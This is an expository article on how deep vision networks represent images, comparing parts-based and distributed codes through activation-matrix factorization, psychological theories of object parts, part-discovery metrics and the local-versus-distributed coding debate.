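# Parts-Based and Distributed Representations in Deep Vision Networks: Which Can People Interpret?

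## How a vision network represents an image

A vision network is a program that takes an image and returns an output, usually the name of an object category. Each of its layers uses weights set during training to turn the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the last layer produces a score for every category. Interpretability researchers study the numbers between the image and the scores. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability research as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do.

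A network that correctly labels a photograph "horse" may have nothing inside it that represents a leg, because a classifier can reach the right label without using the horse at all. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier, built on an older technique than deep networks, that recognised horses in a standard photo collection by a copyright watermark in the corner. When the researchers edited the watermark out, the classifier missed the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The deep network in the same comparison relied on the animal itself, but a network could respond to a horse's outline or coat and still not represent its legs.

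### Units and feature maps

In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the layer's input. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Each filter corresponds to one unit (also called a "channel" or "neuron"). A unit produces one number at every position, and the grid of these numbers is its feature map.

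Most convolutional networks then apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. After a ReLU, a unit can be inactive or active to some degree, but its value is never negative, and much of the later argument about parts depends on this.

In the VGG networks, for example, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The filters don't change the size of the grid, but a pooling step between blocks of layers halves its height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. The grid is halved four times before the last convolutional block (224, 112, 56, 28, 14). That block has 512 units, so its output is a 14 × 14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell,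 or 100,352 numbers for one image.

Each cell lines up with a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but its values depend on a much larger area. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3 × 3 filters cover the same area as one 5 × 5 filter, and three cover the same area as one 7 × 7 filter. Each pooling step widens the area further. Applying this calculation to their 16-layer network gives a window 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer, which is most of the image. A high value in the cell over a horse's knee may therefore come partly from other parts of the image.

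### Patch tokens

The newer design, the vision transformer, comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 224² / 16² = 196 tokens, which again form a 14 × 14 grid. In the base version of the model, each token holds 768 numbers. The word "unit" applies here too, so the 300th number of every token, read across the grid, is the feature map of unit 300. Grid sizes vary a little between models. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) lists several current networks with 14-pixel patches, which give a 16 × 16 grid.

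Each transformer layer adds its result to the token it received, with no ReLU afterward. The result can have either sign, so tokens contain negative numbers. Any method that needs non-negative input has to change before it can handle these tokens.

Transformers also mix information across the whole image at every layer, through an operation called self-attention, and they compute the prediction from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that deleting a pattern from the patch tokens barely changes the scores, because the extra token still contains the information it gathered in the original pass. A deletion test designed for convolutional networks can therefore miss what a transformer relies on.

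### The activation matrix

To look for recurring patterns, researchers put a layer's outputs for many images into one table. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, spell out the steps. Here they are for four photographs of horses and the last VGG block:

1. Run each photograph through the network and keep the 14 × 14 × 512 block of outputs.
2. Take the cells of the first photograph one at a time, left to right and top to bottom, and write the 512 numbers of each cell as one row. This gives a table of 196 rows and 512 columns.
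3. Do the same for the other three photographs and stack the four tables.

The result is the activation matrix A, with 4 × 196 = 784 rows and 512 columns, or 401,408 entries. Each row holds the activations of all 512 units at one grid cell of one photograph, and each column holds one unit's activations across all four photographs. For example, the cell in row 11, column 5 of the third photograph's grid corresponds to row 2 × 196 + 10 × 14 + 5 = 537 of A. In general, n images on an h × w grid, in a layer with c units, give an (n·h·w) × c matrix.

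The table does not record which cells were neighbours. Collins and colleagues note that shuffling the rows would not affect the factorization that follows. If a pattern found in A occupies one compact region of the horse, that compactness comes from the network's activations, because the factorization does not use the cells' positions.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) build their rows differently in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They cut each image into evenly spaced crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size and give it a single row. The mathematics stays the same, but each row then describes a crop that the network processes without its surroundings.

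### Components and heat maps

Each row of A is a point in a space with 512 axes, one per unit. A component is a direction in that space, defined by 512 weights that give the relative activity of the units when some pattern is present. The farther a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the pattern is present.

Suppose a layer has three units and two components, "leg" with weights (2, 1, 0) and "grass" with weights (0, 1, 3). A cell with unit values (4, 3, 3) is then two parts leg and one part grass, because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The middle unit is active in both patterns, so its value alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A component with only one non-zero weight would coincide with a single unit.

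Doing this for every row at once gives

A ≈ ZDᵀ.

The columns of D are the components, and each row of Z gives the amount of each component in the matching cell. The raised T means that the rows and columns of D are swapped so that the sizes fit. The researcher chooses the number of components, k. With k = 3 for the four horses, Z is 784 × 3 and D is 512 × 3, so together they hold 3,888 numbers in place of A's 401,408. This compression loses some information, so the formula uses ≈ rather than =. The usual measure of the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZDᵀ.

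Each column of Z holds one component's strength at all 784 places. Cutting the column into four pieces of 196 and arranging each piece as a 14 × 14 grid gives a heat map for each photograph, which Collins and colleagues then enlarge to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. People look at these enlarged maps to judge whether a component stands for "leg". A leg 20 pixels wide is little more than one cell across, so it appears on the enlarged map as a blob with no usable edge. The factorization also does not name the components, so someone has to look at the map and propose the word "leg", or compare the map with regions that people have already labelled.

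### One form, four methods

Several methods that look unrelated fit the form A ≈ ZDᵀ, as *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restates this result in the notation used here. The methods all minimize the loss, but they place different constraints on Z and D.

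| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The components are at right angles to one another and have length one (DᵀD = I); entries may be negative |
| k-means clustering | Each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so every cell gets exactly one component |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No entry of Z or D is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small trained network computes Z from A, and each row of Z has at most K non-zero entries (some versions use a penalty instead of a fixed limit) |

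PCA has the loosest constraint and reconstructs A best for a given k, but its components can cancel. A cell may be represented as a large amount of one component minus a large amount of another, and Collins and colleagues observe that neither is then easy to interpret alone. Under k-means, components can't cancel, but a cell that contains both leg and grass must count as one or the other. NMF only adds components and never subtracts them, which is why people associate it with parts.

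The constraints measurably increase reconstruction error. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, using ten categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF was only a little less accurate than PCA here, while using components that can only be added together.

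NMF needs a non-negative A, which a ReLU guarantees but a transformer does not. Fel, Lubana and colleagues included transformers in their comparison, so they used variants such as semi-NMF, which keeps Z non-negative but lets D take either sign. This brings back some of the cancelling, because one component can lower a unit's value while another raises it.

None of these constraints requires a component to correspond to a part of an object or to affect the network's decision. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a Saint Bernard on a lawn, where a "grass" component may describe the activations well but have little effect on the label.

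### Scoring a component against a labelled region

Several datasets include hand-drawn outlines of parts such as heads, legs and wheels. To compare a component with one of these outlines, researchers first turn the component's heat map into a region by keeping only the positions above a threshold. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the horse's leg covers 20 cells, the component's region covers 30, and 10 cells belong to both. The total area is 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 cells, so the IoU is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The score is low even though the component's region covers half the leg, because the total area includes the region's 20 cells outside the leg.

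Low IoU for small parts is partly a result of the chosen threshold. Collins and colleagues keep the values above the 75th percentile over the whole set of images, which marks about a quarter of all positions. A part that fills 5% of the image area can then score at most 5 / 25 = 0.2 on its own, however well the component tracks it.

Studies also differ in how they combine images. Suppose a second photograph has an overlap of 1 cell and a union of 10. Collins and colleagues add up the overlaps and the unions across images before dividing, which would give 11 / 50 = 0.22. Pardyl and colleagues compute the IoU of each image and then average, which would give 0.175. Both results describe the same heat maps, so IoU values from different papers are not directly comparable.

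When a method assigns every position to one component, two measures can compare the entire labelling with the annotated parts. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a position's component reveals about its part, and the reverse, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (each determines the other). The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts how often, across all pairs of positions, the two labellings agree on whether a pair belongs together. It then rescales the count so that random assignment scores 0 on average and perfect agreement scores 1.

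*Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (2021) proposed evaluating discovered parts with normalized mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) after finding a flaw in an earlier measure. That measure was the error in predicting landmarks, such as a bird's beak, from the discovered regions. On a standard set of bird photographs, a pretend model that located only the throat had an error of 12.1%, slightly lower than the 12.6% of a real part-discovery system. ARI over the bird's own area clearly separated the two, at −16.2 for the throat and 17.9 for the real system, where 100 is perfect. NMI and ARI also work when the number of components differs from the number of annotated parts.

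The two scores handle finely split parts unevenly. *DeepDPM* (2022), a paper on clustering, warns that NMI only weakly penalises having too many clusters. Pardyl and colleagues report versions of both scores that remove the penalty for splitting by first relabelling each component with the part it most often covers. If annotators drew a single "leg", but one component marks the thigh and another the hoof, only the plain scores fall.

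## What counts as a part

Researchers use the word "part" in at least four ways, and the definition determines whether a thigh and a hoof count as two parts or as one leg. A semantic part is a region that people name, such as a wheel. A shape part is a region that begins and ends at particular bends in an object's surface, whether or not it has a name. A statistical part is a set of pixels or activations whose values rise and fall together across many images. A causal part is a piece whose removal changes the network's output. A wheel might meet all four definitions, but evidence that it meets one is not evidence that it meets the others.

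### Parts that people name

The case for semantic parts comes from the psychology of categories. The same object can be called a vehicle, a car or a two-door car, but people usually call it a car. Rosch (1976) named this middle level the basic level, where categories carry the most information and differ most from one another.

In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) took lists of attributes that people had written for categories and separated the parts ("legs") from everything else ("comfortable"). Parts made up 20% of the attributes for general categories such as furniture, 64% for basic ones such as chair, and 60% for specific ones such as kitchen chair. Judges had edited those lists for logical consistency. In the unedited lists the shares were 38%, 66% and 58%, so the jump from the general to the basic level was smaller but still there. Tversky and Hemenway explain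 the jump by arguing that the name of a part, unlike "red" or "heavy", usually describes both a look and a use. For example, a handle is long, thin and about the size of a hand, and people grasp it.

Murphy (1991) doubted that parts cause the basic-level advantage. He invented categories of rectangles resembling postage stamps, with colours and markings but no intended parts, and people still verified the middle-level names fastest. He argued that categories are easy to use when they are informative and distinct, and that parts merely tend to give real categories these qualities. Tversky and Hemenway (1991), in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, replied that the stamps were a poor model of real categories because they had no functions and all shared one general shape. Neither side disputes that people describe everyday objects largely by their parts,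 but it is less clear whether people need parts to categorise them.

Semantic parts are also less useful than other attributes for telling similar things apart. When Tversky and Hemenway compared ten kinds of bird, the typical part people listed belonged to all ten, while the typical attribute that wasn't a part belonged to only two. A network that distinguishes dozens of bird species may therefore benefit little from detecting wings, and more from detecting their colour.

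People don't fully agree on parts either. When fifteen people rated how good a part each item was, their agreement ranged from 0.21 for the parts of a truck to 0.66 for those of a saw, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Part-whole categorization is culture-specific*, Tilbe, Bohnemeyer and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge parts to be alike by shape or by function, and concluded that the answer varies with culture.

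### Parts that shape marks out

Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, observe that any piece of a surface is trivially a part of it, so a theory needs a rule for choosing which pieces to count. They favor describing an object by its parts and their spatial relations because such a description can work even though nobody sees a whole object at once and some objects, such as hands, change shape.

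Their rule relies on a fact of geometry called transversality. When two solid shapes push into each other at random, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, as where a candle enters a cake. An inward crease is therefore a good place to suspect a join. (They don't claim that the nose was ever separate from the face.)

For a silhouette, the minima rule uses the curvature κ, the rate at which the outline changes direction along its length. Curvature is positive where the outline bulges outward and negative where it bends inward, so a circle of radius r has κ = 1/r everywhere. The rule puts a part boundary at each negative local minimum of κ, which is the sharpest point of an inward bend. On a three-dimensional surface, the same rule applies to the directions of greatest and least bending at each point.

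The familiar picture that can be seen as either a goblet or two faces illustrates the rule. When a face is the object, the minima divide the outline into forehead, nose, lips and chin. When the goblet is the object, inward and outward are reversed, so the minima move and divide the same outline into a base, a stem and a bowl. An experiment with similar outlines compared two altered versions with the original. One was mirror-reversed with two parts swapped, and the other kept the identical outline but exchanged object and background. Nearly everyone judged the first to be more like the original.

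The rule locates boundaries but doesn't fully determine the parts. For example, an L-shaped block has only one inward crease, but people can see at least three sensible ways to cut it. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman therefore added a preference for the shortest cut, which they supported with five experiments.

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, also specifies what the pieces look like. In his theory, the visual system divides an object at deep concavities and matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. Two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for quick recognition. The arrangement matters because the same arc makes a cup when attached to the side of a cylinder and a pail when attached to the top. Biederman later reported, in *Psychophysical Analyses of Perceptual Representations*, that experiments with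 briefly flashed pictures also suggested that people represent objects as arrangements of volumes.

Hoffman and Richards had already objected to such fixed vocabularies, since cylinders suit an animal's limbs but not faces or shoes. Singh and Hoffman (2001) add that a theory of parts needn't assume three-dimensional volumes, and that parts work equally well for describing flat images. A vision network could therefore represent shape parts, although a factorization that ignores the cells' positions can't apply the minima rule itself.

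### Parts that vary together

The argument for statistical parts is that they can describe many images with few numbers. Suppose two units have the values (3, 6), (0, 0) and (5, 10) at three positions. Multiplying the pattern (1, 2) by one number per position (3, 0 and 5) gives all of these values exactly. A method limited to few numbers will use such repeated patterns, and a "part" is then the set of positions where one pattern is strong.

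This argument does not involve names or outlines. A car's two headlights could share one component even though they are apart, and so could a horse and its saddle if every photograph showed a rider. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that transformer features create a further difficulty because different parts of one object also have very similar features. Plain clustering then gives unstable boundaries and sometimes makes a separate part out of a few unusual patches.

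Their own method hides patches of an image and trains a network to restore them using a small shared set of part descriptions. They also had to add penalties to the training. One favours connected regions, another a single part per position, and a third keeps each description close to the features of its own region and far from those of other regions. Without this third penalty, the network tends to mark the entire object as one part, so statistical regularity evidently doesn't determine how big a part should be.

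### Pieces that affect the decision

A causal part is a piece of the image that affects a particular network's output, so psychology can't identify it. The copyright watermark in the horse photographs was a causal part for the older classifier, although it isn't part of a horse. A horse's leg might be a semantic part but have no effect on the label. To test whether a piece is a causal part, researchers remove or replace it, measure the change in the output, and compare that with the change after an equally large edit elsewhere.

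### When a representation can be read as parts

A person can read a representation as a description by parts only if it meets four conditions. The conditions are nearly independent, so a method can meet several of them and still fail.

Spatial confinement means that a component is active in only a small region of the object in any one image. Without it, the component can't be distinguished from one for the whole animal or the scene. Xia and colleagues encourage confinement by penalising differences between neighbouring positions. In an otherwise empty grid, nine active cells have 12 borders with inactive cells if they form a 3 × 3 block, and 36 if they are scattered so that none touch. The block therefore gets a third of the penalty, although both maps mark the same amount of the image. However, a component can be confined without representing a part. Cutting every photograph into numbered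 squares achieves confinement, but square 12 will contain an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

Recurrence requires a component to mark corresponding regions in different images. Hoffman and Richards make a similar demand. Their example is a face described as eyes, nose and mouth at one moment and as "eye-cheek" and "nose-chin" parts at the next. Nobody could match such descriptions to memory. PCA fails this requirement when it is fitted to each image separately because, as Pardyl and colleagues note, component 3 of one image then has nothing to do with component 3 of another. A part doesn't have to appear in every image, since a leg may be hidden. A component can also recur without being confined, as "grass" does.

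A component must also have one meaning. A component that is active on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars doesn't meet this requirement, even if it is compact in every photograph and recurs in thousands of them, because someone who learns only that it is active can't tell which of the two is there. It is fine for one component to mark thighs and another to mark hooves, since each still has a single meaning.

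The last condition is a combination rule that a person can follow. Without one, a reader may recognise every component and still not know what they imply together. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) use such rules to explain a classifier. Each component that covers enough of the image adds a few points, and the label applies if the total reaches a fixed threshold. They call finding useful components and fitting an accurate rule "distinct requirements". People who had studied such rules predicted the network's answer correctly for 60.4% of new photographs, slightly better than chance. Some of their errors came from photographs on which the rule itself disagreed with the network.

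A simple rule can also leave out something important. Adding up areas ignores arrangement, so it couldn't distinguish Biederman's cup from his pail. And a rule can be easy to follow even when its inputs are meaningless, as with an average of pixel brightness.

These conditions don't require a component to have a name or to affect the output. A representation can be entirely readable and still describe things that have no effect on the output.

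### Wheel halves, fur and road

Collins and colleagues found that their factorizations sometimes divided a wheel into upper and lower halves. These halves aren't on any ordinary list of semantic parts. They aren't shape parts either, since a circle has constant positive curvature and the minima rule gives no place to cut it. But the upper half usually sits under bodywork and the lower half against the road, and each cell's activations depend on a wide area around it. The halves can therefore be good statistical parts, and they can be confined, recurrent and single in meaning. Oddly, they are defined by position rather than material, so half a turn of the wheel moves the rubber from each half into the other.

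Fur fails to count as a part for a different reason. It recurs and has one meaning, but it isn't confined, because it is a texture that can cover most of an animal and has no edge of its own. Biederman limits his theory to things with definite boundaries and supposes that people identify sand or snow mainly by texture and colour. Ordinary speech is less strict. Participants in Tversky and Hemenway's studies often gave "wood" and "metal" as parts of a screwdriver, and materials made up 9% of the attributes counted as parts. A component for fur is intelligible, but it is clearer to call it a material rather than a part.

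The definitions conflict most over the road under a bus. In *AtomEx*, one of the components that add points for "school bus" marks the road. It recurs, people recognise it at once, and it may well carry information about the label. But nobody would call it a part of the bus, and the minima rule would separate the tyre from the road. Similarly, when people listed "driver" and "passenger" for cars and buses, Tversky and Hemenway did not count these as parts. If a study counts every recurring region on which a decision depends as a part, it will include roads. Keeping only regions inside the object's outline avoids this but misses context that the network may use.

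### Snouts, heads and the level of detail in part datasets

Named parts can contain other named parts, as a head contains a snout. Hoffman and Richards expected this nesting, because the part boundaries they define depend on the scale at which one examines a surface. A nose is a part at one level of the hierarchy, and a wart on the nose is a part at the next. Annotators have to stop somewhere in that hierarchy, and they stopped at different levels in the standard datasets.

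| Dataset | What annotators marked | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | Outlines of parts in 20 everyday categories | Fine: a dog's eyes, ears and muzzle have their own outlines |
| PartImageNet | Outlines with 40 part labels across 158 categories | Coarse: an animal's head is one part |
| CUB-200-2011 | 15 points, such as the beak, on birds of 200 species | Positions only, with no outlines |

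A component for snouts can match an outline in PASCAL-Part, but the closest outline in PartImageNet is the whole head. Suppose a dog's head fills 100 cells, and four components divide it into fur (40), snout (30), ears (20) and eyes (10). If only one component may match each annotated part, the best possible IoU is 40 / 100 = 0.4. A single component that covers the whole head would score 1. Pardyl and colleagues found that this mismatch accounts for the worst failures of their method *DisParQ*, which were nearly all close-ups of heads. They blame the annotation. That is reasonable if the finer components recur across images, which can't be determined from the score on a single image.

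Scores for the whole labelling have the same bias. Normalized mutual information is

NMI = 2I / (H(part) + H(component)),

where H is the uncertainty about a label in bits and I is the number of bits that the two labels share. Suppose heads and bodies cover equal areas, and a method divides each of them into two equal pieces in exactly the same way in every image. Then H(part) = 1, H(component) = 2 and I = 1, so NMI is 2/3. The adjusted Rand index comes out at 0.5. Neither value reflects a mistake about where the head ends.

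Keypoint tests can fail to distinguish a part from a larger part that contains it. On CUB, Pardyl and colleagues centre a 32 × 32 pixel window on a component's strongest position and check which keypoints fall inside. If the bird's head is about as wide as the window, a component for the beak and one for the whole head can get the same score.

The relabelled versions of NMI and the adjusted Rand index don't penalise splitting, even when the splits follow no pattern. In single training runs, Pardyl and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 components. The share of object cells whose component mostly covers the correct part rose by 4 percentage points, while the score for marking the same part consistently across images fell by more than 10.

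## How distributed codes differ from local and parts-based ones

All four definitions of a part concern the object or the image, and none depends on how many units respond to the part. A component for horses' heads can be confined to one region of the photograph whether it involves one unit or three hundred. A representation can therefore be both parts-based and distributed. People who ask whether a network's representation is "parts-based or distributed" are combining two separate questions, how many units carry a feature and how much of the image or object the feature covers.

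### Two questions and four combinations

The usual definitions come from the chapter *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local code uses one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Neither definition involves position in an image.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what we take it to represent. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make this point with a model of reading in which one layer has a unit for every letter in every position. That layer is a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, because "time" activates four units and each of them is also active for other words. In the same way, a parts-based code is a distributed code for whole objects. For example,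 a layer with one unit for heads, one for legs and one for tails would be a local code for parts and a distributed code for animals.

For a single feature, the two questions give four combinations:

| | Confined to a small region | Covers much of the object or image |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit** (local code) | A unit active only on dogs' snouts | A unit active on anything red, including the whole side of a bus |
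| **Many units** (distributed code) | A pattern over 200 units that appears only on horses' heads | A pattern over 200 units that appears all over a lawn |

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each unit would respond to one feature, such as a snout or the colour red. Some units in the networks they have studied match one feature cleanly, but many don't.

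Researchers use the word "local" for both questions, which adds to the confusion. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, calls a component "local" if it covers a small area of a face and "global" if it covers most of the face. Hinton and colleagues call a code "local" if it has one unit for each thing it represents. A claim that a method gives "local representations" could therefore refer to either the rows or the columns of the table.

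### Why NMF gets both names

In the factorization A ≈ ZDᵀ, each component's column of D shows how many units represent it, and its column of Z shows how much of the image it covers. A component for heads could have non-zero weights on hundreds of units and still be active in only nine cells of a photograph.

Hoyer describes NMF as a way to find parts-based representations, though he warns that it doesn't always find them. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compares single units with NMF components and classes the components as "sparse distributed representations". A component can be both parts-based and distributed, since "parts-based" describes the area it covers and "distributed" describes its units.

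The two descriptions also come from work on different data. Hoyer applied NMF directly to photographs of faces, so each weight in a component belonged to a pixel, and a component with few non-zero weights covered few pixels. In an activation matrix, each weight belongs to a unit, so a component with few non-zero weights uses few units. Information about position is in Z. Making components of deep features sparse, as recommended in the pixel-based work, therefore reduces the number of units they use but doesn't directly reduce the area they cover.

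Factorization also changes which code a person reads. Z has one column per component, so it is a local code for the components even when each component is a distributed pattern over the original units. A heat map shows the values of a single column, and a person can read it without knowing how many units contributed.

### Measuring both with one index

Hoyer proposed an index of how far a list of numbers is concentrated in a few entries. For a list d with p entries, it is

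(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The index is 1 when exactly one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size. With p = 4, √p is 2 and the denominator is 1:

| d | ‖d‖₁ | ‖d‖₂ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 1 | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 |
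| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The index measures axis alignment when applied to a component's column of D, because a value of 1 then means that the component coincides with a single unit. It measures spatial locality when applied to the component's heat map for one image. Examples are easy to compute if m of the p entries are equal and the rest are zero, because ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂ is then √m.

The last VGG block has 512 units and 196 positions. A head component that uses 200 of these units equally would have an axis alignment of (22.6 − 14.1) / 21.6 = 0.39. If it were equally active at nine positions, its spatial locality would be (14 − 3) / 13 = 0.85. A single unit that responds to red and is equally active at 100 positions would have an axis alignment of 1 and a spatial locality of (14 − 10) / 13 = 0.31. The head component is less axis-aligned but more spatially local than the red unit,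 so a single figure for "sparsity" would be ambiguous.

The index has two weaknesses here. It measures how few positions are active but is unaffected by their order, so nine scattered cells score the same 0.85 as nine cells in a block. A separate check is needed to tell whether the active cells are adjacent. The index also depends on the length of the list. The same 200 equally weighted units would score 0.70 in a layer of 2,048 units, so comparisons between layers of different widths need care.

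Hoyer lets the researcher choose which list should be sparse. In his medical example, most diseases are rare but can cause many symptoms, so each disease's list of patients should be sparse, but its list of symptoms need not be. For images, he suggests that both lists might be sparse, because a given object appears in few images and affects a small part of each. A distributed code for a rare object part resembles the medical case, because the part appears in few images but involves many units.

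### The case for distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues' first argument is about capacity. If a network must record the position of a dot on a square, a local code divides the square into separate zones and gives each zone a unit, so 100 units distinguish ten positions along each side. When the network must record k properties, the number of values it can distinguish for each property grows only as the kth root of the number of units. For a feature with six properties, such as the position and direction of an edge in three-dimensional space, a million units would distinguish only ten values of each property.

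The alternative, called coarse coding, gives each unit a large zone that overlaps with many others. The dot activates every unit whose zone contains it, and the combination of active units changes whenever the dot crosses a zone's border. Accuracy is then proportional to the number of borders that a line across the space meets, which gives

accuracy ∝ n·rᵏ⁻¹

for n units with zones of radius r. Doubling the radius for a feature with six properties improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Each unit becomes less informative by itself, but the combination becomes more precise.

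This works only while few features are present at once. If several dots fall within the same zones, the active units no longer identify them. Hinton and colleagues suggest making zones about as wide as the gap between features that occur together. They add that neighbouring features should need similar responses, because their similar patterns have similar effects on the next layer.

Their second argument, about generalization, is also based on that similarity. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it reverses the changes on the units common to all apes, and the fact becomes specific to chimpanzees. A local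 code needs an extra mechanism to generalize in this way because changing the connections of a chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit.

The third argument for distributed codes is that they tolerate damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to map 20 written words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which helped represent many words. The network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit usually made several words slightly less reliable without erasing any of them. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of a different word. When the researchers added noise to the connections, accuracy fell to 64.3%, but retraining restored it quickly. Even words left out of the retraining improved, because all the words shared the same connections.

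None of these advantages makes a code easy to interpret. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated unit provides a "handle" that helps the network's builder know what its pieces stand for. But they warn that this understanding can be an illusion if the whole pattern of interacting units produces the network's behavior.

They also point out that adding the patterns for an object's parts doesn't record how the parts fit together. Their solution is to give each combination of a part and its role its own pattern, and to add those patterns instead. A network that worked this way might have one pattern for a front wheel and another for a rear wheel, neither of which contains a simple "wheel" pattern. A component could then accurately represent a piece of the code and still not match the general part that annotators outlined.

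### Grandmother cells and the case for local codes

The extreme form of a local code is the grandmother cell, a single neuron that responds to someone's grandmother and no one else. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the idea began as a joke. It attracted new attention when researchers found a neuron in a human brain that responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. But the same neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, notes that Quian Quiroga, one of the researchers who made the recordings, did not regard such neurons as grandmother cells in the original sense.

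In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defends a more limited version, in which some neurons each stand for one familiar category, such as a well-known person, object or word. Such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's activity passes a threshold. A partial response to a related person is therefore consistent with this version. Other researchers had presented a failure to find monkey neurons dedicated to unfamiliar human faces as evidence against the theory, but this version only predicts dedicated neurons for familiar categories.

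Plaut and McClelland argue that selective responses are weak evidence for local codes because nobody can test a neuron with every possible stimulus. They cite a study in which one neuron among 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. That neuron might also have responded to other faces, or to a detail that other faces share. They also cite an estimate for the human medial temporal lobe, where researchers have recorded highly selective neurons, that each familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons. The region has about a billion neurons, so roughly two million would respond to each thing, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different things.

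They also ask which things would get their own neuron. A person can recognise a tulip or a slice of toast they have never seen before, so the code can't depend on a neuron reserved for that object. A neuron for all tulips would treat them alike, but some differences between tulips matter in some situations. Bowers replies that his theory never required neurons for unfamiliar individuals. He suggests that one unit could stand for tulips, while the set of neurons active at all levels of the visual system represents how each tulip looks. This answers the objection about numbers, but Bowers thereby accepts a distributed code for individual tulips. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which things the code is supposed to represent locally.

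Artificial networks allow a more complete test, since researchers can record every unit. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, reports that memory networks learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time and local codes when they had to recall sequences. According to Bowers, this is because patterns over the same units blend when several are active at once, so the network can't recover the separate items. A dedicated unit for each item avoids the problem. Images pose a similar difficulty, because a cell of a feature map may cover both a leg and grass.

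In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted local codes in small networks that sorted artificial strings of 500 binary digits into ten categories. They called a unit local if its activations for one category didn't overlap with its activations for all the others. Usually between 0 and 10% of the intermediate units met this definition. Local units were rarer when the network had a separate output unit for each category, as image classifiers normally do. Gale and colleagues therefore expected few local codes in the layer just before the output of a deep network.

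They also dispute the argument that distributed codes tolerate damage better. If training randomly switches off 20% of units at each step (dropout), a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a single dedicated unit survives 80% of the time. The average loss is the same, but two copies of the dedicated unit would both fail only 4% of the time. The average number of local codes was 18 without dropout, 16 at the more usual rate of 20%, 21 at 50% and 74 at 90%. Dropout therefore favours dedicated units mainly at rates that few people use.

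*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that in IT cortex, a high-level visual area of the brain, directions found by k-means clustering were more interpretable than individual neurons. The interpretability scores came from a computer simulation of the judgement task, so they are indirect evidence about people. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, describe the literature as undecided on whether to interpret single units or groups. They recommend interpreting single units as far as possible and using those interpretations to explain the groups.

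### More features than units

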